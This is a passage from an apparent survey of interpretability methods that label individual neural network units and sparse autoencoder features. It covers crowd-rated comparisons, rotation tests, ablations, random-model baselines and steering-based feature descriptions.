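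$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{p_i}{q_i}\,\bar{a}_i\,\bar{c}_i.$$

Here $\bar{a}_i$ and $\bar{c}_i$ are the activation and the raters' judgment, each measured in standard deviations from its average. An image that was 100 times more likely to be picked counts for one hundredth as much. Top-and-random sampling distorts the score because it lacks this correction. Importance sampling achieved the same accuracy with about one thirtieth as many images.

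The raters also made mistakes, about 13% of the time in a trial with known answers. For a rare concept, wrong "yes" answers can easily outnumber right ones. Oikarinen and colleagues used Bayes' rule to combine the answers with a prior, an estimate of how likely the concept was before anyone answered. With a prior of 1%, two "yes" answers raise the probability to only

$$\frac{0.87^2 \times 0.01}{0.87^2 \times 0.01 + 0.13^2 \times 0.99} \approx 31\%.$$

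If SigLIP had instead put the probability at 50%, the same two answers would raise it to 98%. Using SigLIP's estimates as priors cut the number of judgments needed by another factor of about five. Together, the two techniques reduced the cost of reaching the same accuracy from about $108,000 to $720, with 90 images per label and two raters per image.

Every method had to describe each unit with a single label, so Linear Explanations, which normally gives a weighted list of concepts, could use only one. The average correlations were:

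| Method | ResNet-50, fixed prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B/16, fixed prior | ViT-B/16, SigLIP prior | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 | 0.160 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 | 0.125 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 | 0.122 |
| DnD | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 | 0.120 |

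Linear Explanations came first in every column, but the two columns for each network use the same human answers, so they don't confirm the result independently. With the fixed prior, it led the runner-up by 0.02 in the ResNet and 0.03 in the transformer. The standard errors are between about 0.01 and 0.02, so these leads are suggestive but not decisive. The order below first place is even less certain. In the ResNet, DnD was second with the fixed prior, and CLIP-Dissect was second with SigLIP's prior.

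Network Dissection and MILAN are missing from the table because Oikarinen and colleagues could afford only five methods. They had chosen these with an automatic test in which SigLIP judged the images instead of people:

| Method, one label per unit | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 0.297 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.185 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.134 |
| DnD | 0.153 | 0.105 |
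| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.150 |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.034 |
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.019 |

The transformer results are unfair to Network Dissection and MILAN because both methods need activation maps. The transformer's units have only one value per image, so the researchers had to fill a whole map with that value. However, both methods also ranked last on the ResNet, whose units do have maps.

Longer labels didn't always help. Mu and Andreas's three-concept formulas scored 0.140 in the ResNet, little more than Network Dissection's single words. Using three concepts instead of one raised INVERT's score to 0.234 in the ResNet but lowered it to 0.110 in the transformer.

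Oikarinen and colleagues think Linear Explanations did best because it is the only one of the five methods that fits a unit's whole range of activation. The others focus on the images that activate the unit most, so their labels are often too specific to describe weaker activations. This explanation is plausible, but it also means that Linear Explanations was designed to do what the study measured. The researchers add that methods built on large language models sometimes produce very accurate descriptions but are less consistent, and a few bad labels lower their average score. Those methods were also far slower. Labeling the ResNet layer took about 5 minutes with CLIP-Dissect, 55 hours with DnD and an estimated 255 hours with MAIA.

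The study covered only late layers of two networks trained on ImageNet. Network Dissection might do better in early layers or in scene-trained networks, where Broden's vocabulary fits better. Oikarinen and colleagues also expect DnD and MAIA to do better on sparse autoencoder features, which tend to respond to one thing and are easier to describe from their strongest examples. The raters were not experts, which may have favored simple labels over technical ones.

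A more serious concern is that SigLIP helped to write the labels from Linear Explanations, select the methods for the study, pick the images that raters saw, and supply the priors in half of the results. If SigLIP confuses two concepts, these steps may repeat the same mistake. The results with a fixed prior reduce this risk, and Linear Explanations still came first in them, though by a smaller margin. The researchers also had a stake in the outcome, since members of the same group had developed Linear Explanations, CLIP-Dissect and DnD. They replaced the original language models in DnD and MAIA with others that they expected to perform at least as well.

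Even the best average correlation, 0.195, is low. A label with that correlation accounts for about 4% of the variation in a unit's activation, though raters' mistakes and the limit of one label per unit lower the figure somewhat.

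## Whether a single unit is the right thing to label

A better vocabulary might raise the low scores in the crowd study, but a single unit may also be the wrong thing to label. If a network stores concepts in combinations of units, a single unit may have no short description. And a unit with an accurate label may still have little effect on what the network does.

### Rotating a layer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues raised the first of these doubts in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They compared the images that most strongly activate single units with the images that rank highest on random combinations of units. In both cases, the images in each set seemed to share a theme. They found "no distinction between individual high level units and random linear combinations". If so, labeling single units would be no more meaningful than labeling random combinations.

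Bau and colleagues tested this with Network Dissection by rotating the 256 units in the last convolutional layer (conv5) of a scene-trained AlexNet. A rotation replaces each unit with a weighted sum of all the units and loses no information. Suppose one unit has an activation of 10 for dogs and another has 10 for cars, and each is otherwise inactive. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the new units are

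$$r_1 = \frac{a_1 + a_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{a_2 - a_1}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

A dog now gives 7.1 and −7.1, and a car gives 7.1 and 7.1. The first new unit responds equally to both, so neither "dog" nor "car" describes it well, but the two values together still distinguish dogs from cars.

The network's function also stays the same. Let $f(x)$ be the layer's output, $g$ the rest of the network, and $Q$ the rotation. If the rest of the network first undoes the rotation, it computes

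$$g\big(Q^{T}Q f(x)\big) = g(f(x)),$$

because $Q^{T}Q$ changes nothing. If random mixtures were as meaningful as units, Network Dissection should have found about as many concepts after the rotation as before. It found 80% fewer unique detectors. Smaller rotations reduced the number less, and it kept falling as the rotation grew.

In the journal version, Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on networks trained on scenes and on ImageNet. The number of detectors dropped considerably in both, and dropped more in the scene network, which had more detectors to begin with. To test whether later layers could learn from a rotated layer without being given the inverse rotation, they froze the early layers, then reset and retrained the last three. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original units and 51.7% with the rotated ones. The network therefore doesn't need interpretable units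 to classify scenes, although ordinary training produces them.

Zhou and colleagues also found that, for most of the concepts they illustrated, the best single unit had a higher IoU than the best rotated unit. But for some concepts, such as heads, the top images of a rotated unit looked very consistent even though its IoU over the whole dataset was lower. This likely explains the 2013 result, because Szegedy and colleagues had judged only top images. The BERT study similarly found that random directions in a text model had a visible pattern about as often as neurons did.

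### Directions between the axes

The rotation test shows that units are much better than random directions, but not that they are the best directions. A random direction in 256 dimensions mixes all the units, and its largest weight on any one unit is typically about 0.19, or 3.5% of the total squared weight. If a concept depended on three particular units, a random rotation would almost never produce that combination.

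Fong and Vedaldi searched for such combinations in *Net2Vec* (2018). For each concept in Broden, they trained a set of weights $w_k$ to predict the concept's mask from the units' thresholded activation maps:

$$M(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbf{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ converts the sum into a value between 0 and 1. In most cases, they needed several units to represent a concept, and one unit often helped to represent several concepts. Some advantage over single units is unsurprising because the weights are fitted to the concept. But the results are compatible with the rotation test, since Fong and Vedaldi looked for good directions while the rotation picked them blindly.

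One explanation for meaningful directions between the axes is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. An activation vector $x$ is then a sum

$$x = \sum_j a_j f_j,$$

where each $f_j$ is the direction of a feature and most of the amounts $a_j$ are zero. AlexNet's conv5 has 256 units and Broden has 1,197 concepts, so the layer couldn't give every concept a unit of its own. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to recover the directions $f_j$. The encoder calculates how active each feature is, and the decoder multiplies these amounts by learned directions and adds them up to rebuild $x$.

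### Networks that have learned nothing

If labels reflect what a network has learned, they should mostly disappear when its weights are random. This holds fairly well for image units. Object and part detectors appeared in AlexNet only after about 10,000 training steps, and LaViSE found almost none of the annotated concepts in a network with random weights. Color labels are an exception. La Rosa and colleagues got them from untrained networks too, probably because even a random filter can respond more to one color than another.

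*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a similar test on language models, reading features directly from the models' dimensions. The features' average scores were 0.76 to 0.84 in three trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 in copies with random weights, where 0.5 is chance. The random copies scored above chance because similarities between the input vectors partly survive random weights. An unsupervised search for features returned none from two of the random copies and one out of 200 from the third. That feature responded to words including "widely", "itched" and "installed".

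### Switching units off in classifiers

A label describes what activates a unit, but the unit's effect also depends on what the later layers do with its activation. In the simplest case, the layer connects directly to the output, and the score for class $c$ is

$$s_c = \sum_k w_{c,k}\, a_k.$$

Removing unit $k$ changes this score by $-w_{c,k}a_k$, but the label is based on $a_k$ alone. A perfect snow detector has no effect on a class's score if its weight $w_{c,k}$ is zero, and it lowers the score for "beach" if its weight for that class is negative. Units can also be redundant, so removing one of nine building detectors may do little damage if the other eight still work.

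Researchers measure a unit's effect by ablation, which usually means setting its activation to zero and checking what changes. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, examined whether units that strongly prefer one class matter more than others. They measured this preference as

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

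where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for its preferred class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average for all the others. A unit with averages of 9 and 1 scores 0.8. They removed units from networks trained on handwritten digits, small photographs and ImageNet, and found that this score was a poor predictor of how much the network's performance suffered. Selective units are the easiest to label, so this was bad news for anyone who hoped that clearly labeled units would also be the important ones.

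Zhou, Sun, Bau and Torralba replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). They confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of its effect on overall accuracy, but they also measured accuracy for each class separately. Removing a selective unit could sharply lower accuracy on a few classes and leave the rest almost unchanged. Such losses barely change an average over many classes. In a network with 365 scene classes, losing 10 percentage points on one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.03 points.

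A unit can also have a clear label without strongly preferring one scene class. A unit that responds only to snow is easy to describe, but it is active for ski slopes, glaciers and igloos, so its class selectivity is modest.

In their 2020 study of the VGG-16 scene network, Bau, Zhu and colleagues compared labels with effects. For each scene class, they removed the 512 units of the last convolutional layer one at a time and ranked them by how much the network's ability to separate that class from the others fell. They did the ranking on training images and tested the result on new ones. The four most important units for "ski resort" had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows what happened when they removed groups of units, with 50% as chance level for the ski resort task:

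| Units removed | Ski resort accuracy | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The network could hardly recognize ski resorts without 20 of its 512 units, and those 20 were almost enough by themselves to recognize them. Other classes followed the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to an average of 53.0%.

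This is good evidence that single units matter in this layer, but weaker evidence about the labels, because Bau and colleagues chose the units by their effects and looked at the labels afterwards. Snow is a sensible label for a unit that matters for recognizing ski resorts, but many other labels would also have seemed sensible. They did find that units important for more classes tended to have a higher IoU, which connects labels and effects without anyone judging what is sensible.

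Using labels to choose which units to edit is a harder test of the labels. They were somewhat useful for this in MILAN's study of text units, but in the audit of GPT-4's explanations, neurons with high-scoring explanations were mostly no better targets for editing than random ones.

### Switching units off in image generators

The effect of a unit is easier to see in an image generator, because the output is a picture. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues removed units whose labels matched an object and measured how much of that object remained in the generated images. Removing 20 tree units from a network that generates churches eliminated about half the tree area, and the network filled the gaps with plausible buildings. In generated conference rooms, people and curtains were easy to remove, but tables and chairs only shrank.

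They also switched on door units, which produced a door on the wall of a building but not in the sky, so a unit's effect depends on the surrounding image. They then removed 20 units associated with visual glitches. A standard measure of the distance between generated and real images, on which lower is better, fell from 43.16 to 27.14. Removing 20 random units left it at 43.17.

Labels match units' effects more closely in generators than in classifiers, partly because of the order of computation rather than the quality of the labels. A generator computes its units' activations before the picture, so a label based on the picture describes something the unit may have helped to produce, whereas a classifier unit's label describes a cause of its activation. The ablations were still necessary because a unit can be active wherever trees appear without contributing to them.

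### Good labels from random language models

Both questions arose again when researchers began labeling sparse autoencoder features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar magnitude. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each autoencoder and then performed the fuzzing test on marked words.

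In many settings, the scores for trained and random models were similar. The difference was clearer for the smallest model than for larger ones. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which every word received a new random vector each time it appeared, and the resulting features scored near chance. The test can therefore detect a complete lack of structure, but it often fails to distinguish a trained model from a random one.

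A random model still gives each word a consistent vector. If the input is a sum of sparse features, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z,$$

which is a sum of the same features in new directions. The random weights scramble the axes, much like the rotation of AlexNet, and an autoencoder can partly unscramble them. This may be why autoencoders find describable features in random models, while *The Signs Were Always There* reports almost none in the models' own dimensions.

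The features from random models are mostly simple. One deep feature in a random model was active on the word "tasks", and Llama described it as nouns for tasks, responsibilities and jobs. That sounds like an abstract concept, but "tasks" was the only active word in the examples. To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated the share $p_t$ of a feature's activation that falls on each token $t$, and then the entropy

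$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t.$$

This measure is zero if the feature is active on a single token and grows as the activation spreads over more. It rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but was generally lower in the random models and did not rise. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. The study shows that a high average score is possible without any learned concepts. It doesn't show that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models, nor do Heap and colleagues claim that it does.

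### Autoencoders with random parts

A different baseline keeps the trained language model and randomizes the autoencoder. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested whether autoencoders find the right features in data where the true features are known. They built artificial activations from 3,200 feature directions in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three recovered 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

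For real activations, mainly from the language model Gemma 2 2B, they compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the feature directions are random and never change.
- **Frozen encoder:** the directions that determine when each feature is active are random, and training sets only the thresholds and the decoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the feature directions start out random and can change, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting point.

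A language model described 200 features from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to predict which texts activate each feature. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With one common type of autoencoder, the model was right 90% of the time for the fully trained version and 88% for the soft-frozen one. For the frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 70%.

The soft-frozen result is less damaging than it sounds, because the constraint still leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in a new direction, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. By comparison, two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional layer typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The fully frozen versions are better baselines, and they did worse on several measures. They reproduced 58% and 60% of the variation in activations, compared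 with 79% for the soft-frozen version and 85% for a fully trained autoencoder.

The same pattern appeared in a test of causal effects. Korznikov and colleagues used features to edit facts, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. The trained autoencoder scored 0.72 to 0.74 at most settings, the frozen decoder 0.57 to 0.62, the frozen encoder 0.63 at the one setting reported, and the soft-frozen version up to 0.78. Training improves on random directions, but random directions do well enough that a score means little without a baseline. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders in general.

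Work in 2026 used the same kind of control. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used a trained autoencoder to detect the effects of further training on a language model. Detection worked just as well when random directions replaced the autoencoder's features, so it wasn't evidence that the trained features were meaningful.

*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more favorable result. It measures whether the places that strongly activate a feature look alike in images, with zero set at the score of a feature that is equally active everywhere. On this scale, autoencoders with a frozen decoder reached 83% to 87% of the trained autoencoders' score, but the trained ones scored higher in every comparison. Most of the apparent quality came from having sparse features at all, and a smaller part from learning their directions.

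### Disagreement about vision autoencoders

For image networks, it is also unclear which measure of feature quality to trust. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, September 2026) compared several measures on 27 combinations of autoencoder, image network and dataset. These included the monosemanticity score, which measures how similar a feature's activating images are to one another, and the explain-and-simulate score from Bills and colleagues, adapted to images.

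Chiaburu and colleagues adapted the text-based method to images by cutting each image into a 4-by-4 grid and having a captioning model describe every square. A language model then used these captions to guess the concept and predict activations. The score was about 0.35 in one setup and fell to −0.01 when they shuffled the captions, so the captions carry information. The score also correlated at 0.62 with the performance of people who did the same task, but that comparison covered only 14 images and two features, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

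The monosemanticity and simulation scores did not correlate strongly with each other, or with how well the autoencoder reconstructs its input. The autoencoder with the highest monosemanticity score (0.106) had a simulation score of only 0.16, and the one with the highest simulation score (0.43) had a monosemanticity score of 0.001. Choosing the "most interpretable" autoencoder by one measure could therefore mean choosing one close to the worst by the other. Each score is an average over a whole autoencoder, though, so the two might agree better on individual features. The captions also lose visual detail, which could lower the simulation score even for clear features.

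### Labels from effects

Ablations and random baselines show that a feature's activations only partly describe it, so some researchers have based the label on what the feature does. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues did this for language models in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025). Suppose a feature is active on the word "New" and makes the model more likely to continue with "York". A label based on inputs would be "the word New", while one based on outputs would mention York.

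They used two methods to find the outputs. VocabProj multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that converts the model's final activations into token scores, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. TokenChange strengthens the feature while the model processes text and lists the tokens whose scores rise most. A language model then turns either list into a description.

To test the descriptions, the researchers strengthened a feature, let the model write, and checked whether another language model could match the text to the right description. Output-based descriptions did better on this test than the usual ones. Combining both kinds of evidence gave the best results for predicting inputs and outputs. The output-based descriptions also helped the researchers find texts that activate features previously thought to be dead (never active).

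*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, from March 2026, extends the idea to image features. It uses models that combine an image network with a language model. The image network receives a plain white picture, and at a middle layer, the researchers add a feature's direction $w_i$ to the activations $h$ at every position:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha w_i.$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength. They then ask the language model what it "sees". Because the picture is blank, the answer has to come from the added feature, the prompt or the language model's tendencies. Adding random directions instead gave much worse descriptions, so the feature contributes to the answer.

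The method needs no probe set, but its descriptions were mostly worse than those based on a feature's five strongest images. A hybrid, which adds the feature while the model looks at those five images, did best. The researchers generated pictures from each description and compared the feature's activations on them with its activations on ordinary photographs:

| Evidence | AUC, Gemma 3 | AUC, InternVL3 | Average activation, Gemma 3 | Average activation, InternVL3 |
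|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image with the feature added | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Top five images with heatmaps | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Top five images with the feature added | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.25 |

These scores favor labels based on activating images because they measure whether a description predicts what activates the feature, not how well it predicts the feature's effects.

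Steering can avoid the old problem of confusing a bird with its branch. For one feature, the top images led to a description of a bird on a flowering branch, while steering led to one of thin, tangled branches with berries. The researchers looked at the 300 features for which the two methods differed most in IoU. With heatmaps on InternVL3, the top images produced an animal label for 125 features that steering had described as background. When the researchers hid the inactive parts of the images instead of using heatmaps, that number fell to 19. Masking therefore solves most of this problem without steering. Because the 300 features were selected for disagreement, they are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

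The steering method still relies on a language model to describe the effect. In *From Activation to Intervention* (November 2026), Gu, Beattie and colleagues show the effect as an image instead. They strengthen or weaken a feature in the image network's activations, then reconstruct the image with a trained decoder. The images that most strongly activated one feature showed birds with pale tails, so the feature could have represented color, posture or flight. Strengthening it turned the tail white, suggesting that it represented color.

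In a test of whether such pictures help, GPT-5.6 Terra predicted which of two similar photographs activated a feature more. Given only examples of strong and weak activation, it was right 67.9% to 76.9% of the time across eight combinations of dataset and image network. Adding the reconstructed pictures raised accuracy in seven of the eight, by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points, and lowered it by 0.7 points in the other. The examples of weak activation had raised accuracy much more, by up to 6.9 points.

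The edits are also imprecise. Gu and colleagues ran the reconstructed images through the network again to check whether the feature had changed in the intended direction. Features of single image patches did so 64.4% of the time, where chance would give about 50%. Features that summarize the whole image, which they changed through a combination of patch features, did so 87.0% of the time. A picture of what a patch feature supposedly does can therefore be misleading, and this check is a simple way to find the pictures to ignore.
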